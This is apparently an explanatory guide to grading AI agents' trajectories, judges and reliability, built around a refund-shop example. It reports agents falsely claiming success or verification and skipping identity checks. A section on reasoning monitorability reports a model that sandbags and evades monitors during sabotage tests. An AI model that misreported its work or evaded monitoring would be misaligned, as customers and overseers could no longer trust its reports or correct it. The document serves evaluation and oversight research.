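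The rule doesn't mention `check_policy`, because the shop never required the agent to call it. An agent that skipped it would pass this task, where the order qualifies for a refund. To find out whether that agent pays refunds it shouldn't, the shop needs a second task with an order that doesn't qualify.

To apply τ-bench's stricter rule on authentication, the shop could add a condition that verification must come before `get_order`, which would fail run E.

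## Judging reasoning and rule-following along the trajectory

The shop can write its rule about identity checks as code because the rule concerns named tool calls and their order. Code can't easily check whether the agent explained the refund clearly, invented a reason for paying, or followed a policy document with dozens of instructions in ordinary English. Evaluators use model judges for these questions, but the judges also make mistakes and need testing.

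### What to show a judge and what to ask it

A judge can only find a mistake that shows up in what it reads. If the shop gives it only the customer's request and the agent's reply, runs A and B look identical, so even an excellent judge can't tell that run B skipped the identity check.

Such a judge can still appear to work. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted faults into copies of them. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the fault, for four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It can't have detected those faults, because it read the same text for the faulty run as for the clean original. It must have flagged those replies for some other reason. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the false alarms:

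`paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from`

A judge that guesses scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs, scoring 1. When it read every step but was told to judge only the reply, it scored 0.69. Evaluators therefore need to tell the judge to check the steps as well as show them to it. Real runs are messier than a scripted support desk, so the judge would probably score lower on them.

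The judge applies a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In Anthropic's refund example, the rubric covers empathy, clarity, and whether the agent's reply was grounded in the results of the tool that fetches the policy. The judge needs those results to assess grounding, but it needs only the conversation to assess empathy.

Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension. If the agent in run B is warm and clear, a single judge could let that good impression affect its verdict on the rules. Separate verdicts also show which criterion an agent failed, and the evaluator can check each one against human labels. Vague criteria produce inconsistent verdicts. For example, "The agent handled verification properly" leaves the judge to decide what is proper. The shop could instead require that "`verify_identity` succeeded before the agent called `issue_refund`", which code can check without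 a judge.

Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Suppose the judge must decide whether the customer agreed to the form of the refund, but she did so in an earlier phone call that isn't in the log. If the judge can only answer yes or no, it has to guess, and evaluators can't tell that guess from its other verdicts. If it can answer "Unknown", a person can review the case. Evaluators should report these answers separately, because counting them all as passes or all as failures would also be guessing.

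### Checking each thought against earlier tool results

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method for judging reasoning without a reference trajectory. TRACE is designed for agents that write a short thought before each tool call. After each call, software adds the tool's name, input and output to a list called the evidence bank.

For each thought, a judge decides whether the evidence from earlier steps supports it. If the agent in run C had written "The refund has gone through", the judge should have flagged the thought, because the evidence bank would have contained no call to `issue_refund`. TRACE also flags thoughts that rely on knowledge from the model's training, even when that knowledge is correct, because it evaluates tool use. When a tool fails, the judge checks whether the agent acknowledges the failure in its next thought and tries a sensible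 alternative.

To measure waste, the judge looks back from a correct final answer and picks out the smallest set of evidence that leads to it:

`efficiency = necessary pieces of evidence / all pieces of evidence`

This formula suits question answering, where an agent calls tools to gather information, but not the refund task. The result of `issue_refund` is enough to support the statement that the agent has refunded 40 dollars, so on a literal reading the identity check is unnecessary. Run A would then score 0.25 and run B 0.5. The shop would have to tell the judge which checks are compulsory.

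To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues took reference trajectories from GTA, a benchmark of questions that agents answer with tools, and inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and unavailable tools. Five models then judged the resulting trajectories with and without the evidence bank. With the bank, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps rose from 86.1 to 94.6 percent, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 55.7 to 70.5 percent. The bank helped less with unsupported thoughts. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 89.7 to 95.2 percent, but o3-mini's stayed at 94.7 percent.

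These accuracies count every step, including the sound ones, so a judge that flagged nothing could still score well if flaws were rare. Flaws that researchers insert may also be easier to spot than those agents make on their own.

The method separates agents that give equally good answers. GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Qwen-72B all had an overall accuracy of 52 or 53 percent on GTA, but when a tool failed, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-72B adapted about 80 percent of the time and o3-mini about 63 percent. The support score needs the same caution as step counts, though. Because it tended to give up, Mistral-7B had almost no unsupported thoughts but an accuracy of 1.5 percent.

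### Extracting rules from the agent's instructions

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built AgentPex to check whether an agent followed its rules, which TRACE doesn't do. A language model reads the agent's instructions and extracts the rules they state explicitly. In the airline policy of τ²-bench, it found 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order and combination of steps. It also lists forbidden sequences of calls and the arguments that each tool accepts. For each task, it predicts a plan and a final state.

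Separate judges then check the run against each set of rules. They are prompted to turn the rules into a checklist, find the relevant evidence, compare it with the rules, and count the violations. Each judge gives a score out of 100 based on the number and severity of violations. The overall score can't exceed the lowest score on the criteria AgentPex treats as critical.

In one run, a customer called Sophia has seven flight reservations and suspects that some are duplicates. The agent finds the clashes, cancels two bookings and gets the full τ²-bench reward, but AgentPex scores the run 85. Four times, the agent writes to Sophia and calls a tool in the same message, which the policy forbids. It also breaks a rule against subjective comments by telling her that her itinerary now makes more sense. It doesn't fetch the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That would be sensible,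 but the step comes from AgentPex's predicted plan, not from a rule AgentPex extracted.

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 τ²-bench runs by three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, got the full reward in 58 of its runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them. But 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs involved writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which a customer would hardly notice. Others could matter more, such as the 11 cases where Claude did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the calculator.

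An average score can also hide the violation that matters most. On the rules about steps, o4-mini averaged 80.6, GPT-4.1 63.7 and Claude 59.2. But only o4-mini skipped a required authentication, the same fault as in run B, and it did so seven times. A shop that chose by average score would have picked o4-mini.

There is little evidence that AgentPex's judges are accurate. People reviewed 13 violations flagged in telecom runs and agreed with all of them, but they could see the judge's verdict as they did so. They also reviewed two runs that the judge had marked compliant, which is far too few to estimate how many violations it misses. Sharma and colleagues scored each run only once, so they don't know how much the scores would change if they repeated the scoring. An agent can also lose marks twice for one mistake if the model has put the same rule in two lists.

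The checks cost about 2 cents and take about 139 seconds per run, which is low enough to use them on every test. Many of them don't need a judge, however, because code can check things like whether a message contains both text and a tool call. Sharma and colleagues favour separating rules that code can check from those that need interpretation. The shop could have a model extract the rules once, have a person correct the list and decide which rules are compulsory, and keep the judge for questions such as whether a comment was subjective.

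### Judging a run in stages

A judge that reads a whole run at once may miss a small mistake among hundreds of steps, but if it reads each step alone, it may count a harmless retry as an error. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the run into stages that end at milestones like those in ToolSandbox.

DynSTEER needs no reference trajectory. Before the run, a language model drafts up to six plans from the task description and the list of tools. Code discards any plan that is inconsistent or names a nonexistent tool, and the software keeps the milestones that appear in a majority of the remaining plans. During the run, an action can complete a milestone only if the earlier milestones it depends on are complete. The software then evaluates everything since the last milestone that every valid route must pass through.

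The evaluation uses three levels of judge. Code checks formats and error messages, a general model judge scores several qualities together, and a specialist judge examines one quality at length. If a stage scores 0.80 or more with little uncertainty, only code checks the next stage. A quality moves up a level if it scores below 0.60 or the judge is unsure about it, and goes straight to the specialist if it scores below 0.40. The software can stop a run for a dangerous action, persistently poor work or a long period without progress.

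Shi and colleagues tested DynSTEER by replaying complete recordings of four agents, so no run was actually stopped early. The agents had attempted 509 ToolSandbox scenarios and 39 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Early stopping would have saved 17.7 percent of the steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Whether that is a real saving depends on how many of the stopped runs would have recovered.

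The other main result is that DynSTEER separates the agents more clearly. Shi and colleagues measure this as follows:

`discriminability = (standard deviation / mean) × √(share of pairs more than 1 point apart)`

On ToolSandbox, discriminability rose from 0.027 under whole-run evaluation to 0.050 with DynSTEER. But a larger spread in scores doesn't mean the judge is more accurate. After each stage, DynSTEER gives more weight to the qualities on which the agent did badly. This lowers weak agents' scores further, even if the individual marks are no better than before. Early stopping accounts for most of the gain. In a smaller test, discriminability was 0.053 with early stopping, 0.029 without it and 0.023 for whole-run evaluation.

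The comparison with human experts is more informative, though it covers only the milestones and dangerous actions, not the scores. DynSTEER found 75 percent of the dangerous actions that ToolSandbox's experts listed, and 92 percent of the actions it named as dangerous were on their list. A developer could use DynSTEER to save money on hopeless runs, but it shouldn't be the only protection against a harmful call.

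### How far judges agree with people

AgentRewardBench (2025) was the first benchmark to compare model judges with experts who had reviewed the same agent runs on websites. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that no judge did best everywhere. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge on the kind of run it will grade.

The simplest measure is the percentage of verdicts on which the judge and a person agree, but this can mislead when most verdicts are the same. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an extreme case, with a formal check in place of the person. The formal check and a model judge each decided whether the tool results supported an agent's answer, and they agreed on 77.6 percent of 1,917 runs. But the judge accepted only 6.4 percent of the answers and the formal check 20.9 percent. Two graders who accepted answers at random at those rates would agree 75.4 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa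 corrects for this:

`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Here it is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.09, because the 77.6 percent agreement is barely above the 75.4 percent expected by chance.

Judges tend to agree with people more when the criteria are specific. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, kappa was 0.94 on whether the agent had completed the task. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge written grading notes for each subgoal and reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa was 0.68 for task success and 0.53 for five aspects of dialogue quality. The comparison is loose because the tasks and judges differ, but people also agree less with one another about quality.

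Disagreement among human raters limits what a judge can achieve. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had two people rate how agents explained the inner workings of a model. The raters agreed less about whether the agent's plan for validating its explanation was sound than about its final output, so the paper dropped the plan as an official measure. A fair comparison between human raters and a judge also gives both the same material. For *MM-ToolSandbox* (2026), three experts independently labelled 100 runs using only the judge's instructions, criteria and records, without seeing its verdicts.

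Agreement on the verdict doesn't show that the judge's explanation is right. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had judges look for errors at each step of customer-service and coding runs, and professional data scientists then reviewed the flags. About 88 percent of the best judge's flags pointed to a real error, but only about 65 percent also came with a correct explanation. In nearly a quarter of its flags, then, the error was real but the explanation was wrong, and a developer who followed it could have fixed the wrong thing.

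The reviewers in *Counsel* read only runs with at least one flag, so their figures can't show what the judges missed. Pisupati and colleagues chose this to save effort, since checking the flags in one customer-service run already took about 20 minutes. But an evaluator who never reads unflagged runs can't tell a well-behaved agent from an inattentive judge. *Catching One in Five* argues that evaluators should use the judge's error rates to correct the score they report, with an estimate that can be written as:

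`true violation rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)`

Suppose a judge flags 10 percent of the shop's runs. It catches half of the violations in a human-labelled sample and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good runs. The estimated true violation rate is then (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or about 17 percent. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the labelled sample, which must include enough violations to measure the detection rate.

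### Biases in the judge

According to *BabelJudge* (2026), judges that compare two runs have the same biases as judges of ordinary text. They may prefer the first run or the longer one, and may give a different verdict when asked again. Evaluators can test for these problems by swapping the order, padding a run with useless steps, and repeating the question. *OmniStepBench* (2026) warns that judges may also infer success from plausible output without checking that the work took place.

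A judge may also favour models from its own family. Pisupati and colleagues describe this bias as well documented for language models in general, and the TRACE results show why it is difficult to measure. Four judges scored how well evidence supported the same agents' thoughts, with 1 as the best score. Llama-3.3-70B gave its smaller relative Llama-3.1-8B 0.95, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 0.68. The gap may reflect general leniency rather than favouritism, because the Llama judge was also the most lenient of the four towards the Claude, Mixtral and both Qwen agents. Claude scored its own model lower than the other three judges did. To detect family bias, an evaluator has to compare how a judge scores its relatives with how it scores other agents of similar quality.

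The same question arises for AgentPex. Its judge was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, two of the three agents were also OpenAI models, and the third, Claude, had the lowest overall score. Code can count Claude's most common violation, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. DynSTEER used Qwen3-Max as both the judge and one of the agents. Qwen3-Max gave itself the lowest score on ToolSandbox, so any favouritism was too weak to lift it above the others.

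The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a developer whose models aren't in the test. *AgentLTL* took a similar precaution by choosing a judge that wasn't among the agents. Evaluators can also add a second judge. *iPrefBench* rescored every run with one and got a kappa of 0.92 between the two judges' verdicts on task success. Agreement like this rules out a quirk of one model, but two judges can share a mistake, so evaluators still need human labels.

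### What written reasoning is evidence of

Suppose that in run B the agent had written, "Only the account holder would know the order number, so this must be her." The reasoning is coherent, because the conclusion follows from the premise. But no tool result supports it, since the agent never checked the customer's identity.

In run A, the agent might have written, "The identity check succeeded, so I can pay." This thought is coherent and supported, and it would pass under TRACE. It still may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model decided to pay. The model might have paid regardless of the check's result. An evaluator can test this by replaying the run with a failed identity check. If the agent still pays, the successful check wasn't the reason for the payment. If it refuses, the check mattered, though the written sentence may not have influenced the decision.

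In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, editing the evidence changed the model's reasoning more than its behaviour, so a judge that scored only the reasoning would have recorded an improvement.

Reasoning that isn't fully faithful can still help a monitor. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers called reading a model's reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents.

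In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) finds that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports the measure of control as 60.9 percent for Astra and 16.1 percent for Sol.

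In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. In most of these tests, staff told the model to evade monitoring, so the results show what it can do but not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

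OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the monitors relied partly on the written reasoning, some of that drop could have occurred because Astra's reasoning reveals less. To find out, evaluators would need graders that assess only actions and their effects. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the reasoning.

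Written reasoning is therefore more useful for spotting possible violations than for ruling them out. If the shop's agent writes that it will skip the identity check to save time, someone should investigate, even if the agent then runs the check. If it writes that it has verified the customer, the shop should look for a successful `verify_identity` call in the log.

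## Combining outcome and trajectory scores

Checking both the stored data and the agent's conduct gives the shop two results for every run. Leaderboards and release reports often include only one number, so someone has to decide how much to lower the score when an agent completes a refund but breaks a rule.

### Good and bad outcomes, good and bad conduct

The five refund runs fill three of the four possible combinations.

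| | Agent kept the rules and reported truthfully | Agent broke a rule or reported falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Customer got the refund | A, D, E | B |
| Customer got no refund | None | C |

Run B is the corrupt success and run C the false success.

Run C's classification depends on what counts as conduct. Its agent followed the shop's only rule, and its one fault besides the missing payment was the closing message. If the shop ignored that message, run C would move to the empty cell, which is also where a run would go if the agent got an error from `issue_refund` and told the customer. That customer would know to try again, while the customer in run C waits for money that isn't coming. The shop therefore has good reason to treat truthful reporting as part of conduct.

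Evaluators have to read both passed and failed runs to find these faults. False successes are all among the runs that the outcome grader failed. Corrupt successes are all among the runs it passed, so a team that reads only failed runs will miss them.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on τ-bench and checked the successful runs for violations. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four axes:

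- Utility is whether the run passed the benchmark's own test.
- Efficiency covers turns, tool calls, time, the amount of text processed and any redundant calls.
- Interaction quality covers the customer's experience, such as how many messages she had to write and whether the agent respected her wishes.
- Procedural integrity is whether the agent's actions and statements agree with the policy and the tool results.

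The method then applies a gate that sets the whole score to zero if the agent breaks any of six conditions, much like the minefields in ToolSandbox. Four of the conditions come from procedural integrity and two from interaction quality. The examples below apply them to the refund task.

| Condition | What the judge compares | How a refund agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions with the policy | It pays before verifying the customer |
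| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with its text | It mentions a refund fee that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | Claimed actions with actual calls | It announces a refund it never issued |
| Data faithfulness | Stated facts with tool results | It misquotes the price of the order |
| Intent adherence | Actions with the customer's wishes | It issues store credit after she asked for cash |
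| Question fulfilment | Her questions with the replies | It ignores her question about when the money will arrive |

Each condition is worth 1 if the agent met it and 0 if not, and the gated score is their product with the benchmark's own result:

`gated success = success × the six conditions multiplied together`

The gate does not include efficiency, so run D's repeated fetches would not count against it. Cao and colleagues also left out tone, use of the right account and protection of personal data, because all three models scored perfectly on them.

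GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the airline and retail tasks four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 also judged the runs, using the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. The table also gives pass^4, the probability that all four runs of a task succeed.

| Domain and model | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
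|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail, Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail, Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Airline, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on ordinary success but much lower with the gate applied. A shop choosing by the benchmark's own score would have picked Mistral, which more often broke a rule or misled customers.

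GPT-5's problem in retail was mostly inconsistency. It produced at least one fully compliant success on 87 percent of the tasks, compared with 92 percent without the gate. But all four of its attempts were fully compliant successes on only 24 percent of the tasks.

Some of the corrupt successes were serious. In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The run passed because the database hadn't changed, although the colleague might have relied on the note and paid her compensation she wasn't due. In another run, Mistral quoted a customer $69 for an upgrade, then charged his gift card $209 after he agreed. That run also passed, because the upgrade was the one he had asked for.

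Most of the corrupt successes, however, were unlike run B. Of the 131 that the team counted in the airline tasks, only 50 involved an action or decision that the policy forbade. In the rest, the agent misinformed the customer, didn't do what it had announced, or mishandled a request or question. Kimi most often misstated the policy, in one case by inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation. The 27 percent for GPT-5 therefore doesn't mean that it skipped a required check in 27 percent of its successes.

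### How reliable the corrupt-success figures are

Cao and colleagues checked the judge in three ways. They used code to check 238 cases in which the judge had flagged an unnecessary or forbidden call, and found a call outside the reference solution in 215. This is weak confirmation, because an extra call isn't always wrong. They also reviewed a random sample of 150 findings about other errors and agreed with 134. Finally, they read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed 124.

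These checks suggest that few of the violations the judge reported were false. But they did not look for violations it had missed, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents, and it scored best. Reviewers agreed with 94 to 95 percent of the corrupt-success labels for each of the three models, so there is no sign that GPT-5 wrongly flagged the other models' runs more often than its own. It may still have judged its own mistakes more leniently.

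The simulated customer caused some of the apparent violations. It sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no turn to act. The judge then marked the agent down for not doing what it had promised. In one such run, GPT-5 had refused to cancel or change a ticket, as the policy required, and offered the customer a new booking that the policy allowed. If GPT-5 had made that booking, τ-bench would have failed the run, because the goal state contained no new booking. A gate can only lower a score, so it can't correct an outcome grader that wrongly fails a run.

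The gate also gives every violation the same score of 0, whether the agent leaves a question unanswered or cancels a ticket against the policy. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

Gated scores also fall as an evaluator adds conditions, even if the agent is just as likely to meet each one. Suppose an agent meets each of six conditions in 95 percent of runs, independently of the others. It will meet all six in 74 percent of runs, and in four runs out of four on only 29 percent of tasks. A gated score is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for each condition.

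### Detecting false success

Advani's figures of 45 to 48 percent for false claims in failed airline and retail runs are averages over eight model families. Across all three domains, the share ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to explain why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. In the AppWorld runs, false claims made up 88.2 percent of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1 percent on the hardest. These are shares of failures, so an agent that rarely fails can have a high share and still make few false claims.

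An agent that fails a task may also claim to have checked its work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed all 45 failures of Kimi K3, run in the openJiuwen scaffold, on a set of command-line tasks. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these 35, the agent had noticed the problem that later caused the failure but attributed it to something else, such as its own test code.

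Advani tested whether model judges could detect false successes on τ²-bench, using 295 runs, five judge models and five prompts. The test used AUROC, the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best judge reached 0.64. A small classifier that weighed words and pairs of words reached 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data and took about a millisecond per run.

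The judges did badly because they took confident language as a sign of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated failure as 0.27 to 0.36 less likely when the agent closed with a confident message than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Telling the judges to check each step didn't solve the problem, and neither did giving them the full task specification. Part of the classifier's advantage may come from training, since it had learned from labelled runs which wording tended to accompany failure, and the judges had no such examples.

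The rest of the run was nearly as useful for detecting false successes as the closing message, whose phrases Advani had used to label them. A version of the classifier trained without that message scored 0.924, against 0.934 for one trained on the message alone, so the classifier had not merely relearned the labelling rule. Both figures come from an easier test in which training and test runs could share tasks.

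Another comparison in the study exaggerates the classifier's lead. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, the classifier found 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge found 13 percent. Of the flagged runs, 50 percent were false successes for the classifier and 58 percent for the judge. These figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of all the classifier's runs but about 45 percent of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of its runs could have found only about 22 percent of them. The classifier was still much better, because the share of false successes rose from 7 percent among all its runs to 50 percent among those it flagged, while the judge's share rose only from 45 to 58 percent.

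The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful than it looks because it measures only how well the classifier separated false claims of success from admitted failures. A developer could already tell these apart by reading the status each agent filed. Developers need to know whether a claim of success is true, and the AppWorld test could not measure that because it included no real successes.

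A team using such a classifier would need labelled runs from its own domain. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, the classifier scored only 0.66 to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest version scored 0.79 to 0.83. Half the flags were wrong even at the 10 percent level, so Advani recommends using the classifier only to choose which runs a person should read.

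Judges may do better when they see the final state. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents controlled a robot. Claude Code ended 82.1 percent of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex ended 70.9 percent that way. A fresh judge that saw only the agent's last camera images recognised 70.2 percent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 percent of Codex's. These rates don't show how many true claims the judge would also have rejected, but they suggest that the images often contained enough evidence to expose the failure.

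In a sandbox, the shop can usually check a claim without a judge or a classifier. If the agent says it issued a refund, code can check the database for it. A classifier is more useful after release, when there is no goal state to compare with.

### Three records of each run in Claw-Eval

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that scores completion and conduct in the same run. Its 300 tasks range from sorting email to drawing a floor plan from a video.

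Each run has three phases. During setup, the software creates a new container with the task's files and starts any mock services outside it. During execution, the agent works only through its tools. Judging starts after the agent has stopped. The software waits until then to copy the grading scripts and reference answers into the container, so the agent can't read the answers while it works.

The software keeps three records: an execution trace of the agent's tool calls and what they returned, service logs of the requests each mock service received, and a snapshot of the files and other results at the end. In run C, the payment service's log would contain no refund request, whatever the agent had told the customer.

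The score for a run is:

`score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)`

Completion is a weighted score on the task's rubric, which has about seven items on average. Robustness is the share of tools with injected faults that the agent later got to work, or 1 if there were no faults. The weights α and β add up to 1, and Ye and colleagues set them at 0.8 and 0.2. Safety multiplies the result, so a safety score of 0 makes the whole score 0. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75.

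In the main comparison of 14 models, the team injected no faults, so robustness was always 1. Every safe run therefore got 0.2 regardless of how much of the task the agent completed, and a completion score of 0.69 was enough to pass.

This could let a false success pass. Suppose the shop gave the payment 30 percent of the completion marks and the agent in run C earned all the other marks. The run would score 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76 and pass even though no refund was made. The shop could prevent this by making the payment a condition for passing.

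### What a judge missed without the service logs

Ye and colleagues compared their grading, which combines code and a model judge, to a model judge working alone. The lone judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw the grader's source code and the full transcript, including every tool call, but not the service logs or the final snapshot. In more than 2,000 runs by five models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined grading found. It also missed 15 of 118 robustness problems, a smaller share, probably because error codes are easy to see in a transcript.

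The safety sample is very small, so the 95 percent confidence interval around its 44 percent rate (12 of 27) runs from about 28 to 63 percent. The uncertainty is greater if several violations came from the same task. The interval for robustness is narrower, at about 8 to 20 percent.

The violations appear to be real. Two people reviewed all the missed cases without knowing which grader had flagged them, and they confirmed all 12 safety violations and 13 of the 15 robustness problems. They also reviewed 50 cases in which neither grader had found anything, and they found a problem in two. Most runs had no flag, so even a low miss rate could leave more undetected violations than the 27 that the combined grading found.

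Missing logs explain only part of the judge's failure. Some violations were visible only in the logs or final files, but the code found safety violations by matching tool-call arguments, which were also in the judge's transcript. The judge sometimes treated the agent's action as acceptable instead of applying the rule. Having code check any rule that names a specific call or argument may therefore help more than giving a judge more records.

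Claw-Eval still uses model judges for what code can't check, such as the quality of a written answer. The judges gave exactly the same score as people on 95 percent of 300 sampled items. In the simulated professional consultation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the customer, judged the answers and was also one of the agents tested. It passed all three runs of a task more often than any other model in those tasks, so these results need the same caution as GPT-5's in Procedure-Aware Evaluation.

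### Averages, gates and separate scores

Suppose the shop gives each refund run 1 or 0 for completion, and 1 or 0 for safety, meaning that the agent paid nobody it hadn't verified. An equal average and a gate then give these scores:

| Run | Completion | Safety | Equal average | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D and E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| An agent that does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

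Under the average, paying an unverified customer scores the same as doing nothing. Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If safety counts for 80 percent of the score, run B drops to 0.2, but the idle agent rises to 0.8.

A weighted average is reasonable when the shop would accept a loss on one quality for a gain on another. For example, it might prefer an agent that takes a few seconds longer but explains refunds more clearly. Averages suit speed, cost and clarity, and the shop can use them to rank runs A, D and E once all three have passed. It should fix the weights before it sees the results so that it can't choose weights that favour the agent it already likes.

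A gate is defensible when no amount of good work would make up for the violation and the grader can detect it reliably. The identity check meets both conditions, because a friendlier message would never make up for skipping it and code can find the missing call. A judge's opinion about whether the agent answered every question is a poor gate, because one false alarm fails the whole run. If a judge checked six conditions and raised a false alarm on each in 2 percent of runs, a flawless agent would fail 11 percent of its runs and at least one of four runs on 38 percent of tasks. AgentPex's rule, which caps the overall score at the lowest critical score, is a more lenient option when violations differ in severity.

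The gate gives run B, run C and the idle agent the same 0, although a developer would fix each of them differently. Separate scores can distinguish them. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a safety benchmark for agents that use websites, reports the completion rate, the rate of completion without any policy violation, and the frequency of each kind of violation. The first rate minus the second is the share of all runs that were corrupt successes.

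Separate scores can mislead if readers see only one. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software with 555 tasks, of which 165 forbid certain actions or protect certain data. Agents respected all the restrictions in 84.8 to 95.2 percent of those 165 tasks, but every model's completion rate was 8.8 to 20 percentage points lower on them than on the other tasks. An agent can respect a restriction without finishing the work, so the compliance rate alone would make some agents look more useful than they are. The restricted tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't show that the restrictions caused the failures.

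Two separate rates also don't show how often an agent completed the task and followed the rules in the same run. If it completes 80 percent of its runs and follows the rules in 80 percent, it may have done both in anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. The shop can avoid this by publishing the number of runs in each of the four combinations of outcome and conduct. Readers can then calculate an average or a gated score. Separate reporting is the best choice when readers disagree about how heavily to penalize a violation, but it won't produce a ranking if one agent completes more tasks and another breaks fewer rules.

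Even a strict gate has less effect when the shop averages scores over many runs. An agent that pays two unverified strangers in 100 otherwise perfect runs has a gated score of 0.98, so the shop should report the two violations beside the score.

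## Measuring reliability over repeated and disturbed runs

An agent that pays a refund correctly today may fail on the same request tomorrow. Evaluators run each task several times to find out how often that happens. They can also disturb the runs, for example by making a tool time out or rewording the customer's request. The reliability they report depends heavily on how they summarise the results.

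### One success or all successes

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. It comes from tests of code generation, where a developer can ask for ten programs, run the tests and keep one that passes. pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench because eight customers with the same request should all get the right answer. When k is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

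An evaluator could estimate pass^8 by running a task eight times and checking whether every run succeeded, but this yields only a yes or a no. It is better to run the task n times, count the c successes, and consider every group of k runs that could be drawn from the n:

`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

`pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)`

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The first formula gives the share of groups of k runs with at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every run succeeded. The evaluator calculates each share for each task and then averages over the tasks.

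Suppose the five refund runs all came from one agent. They form ten possible pairs, which give these results:

| What counts as a success | Successful runs | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right outcome | A, B, D, E | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The right outcome with no rule broken | A, D, E | 0.9 | 0.3 |

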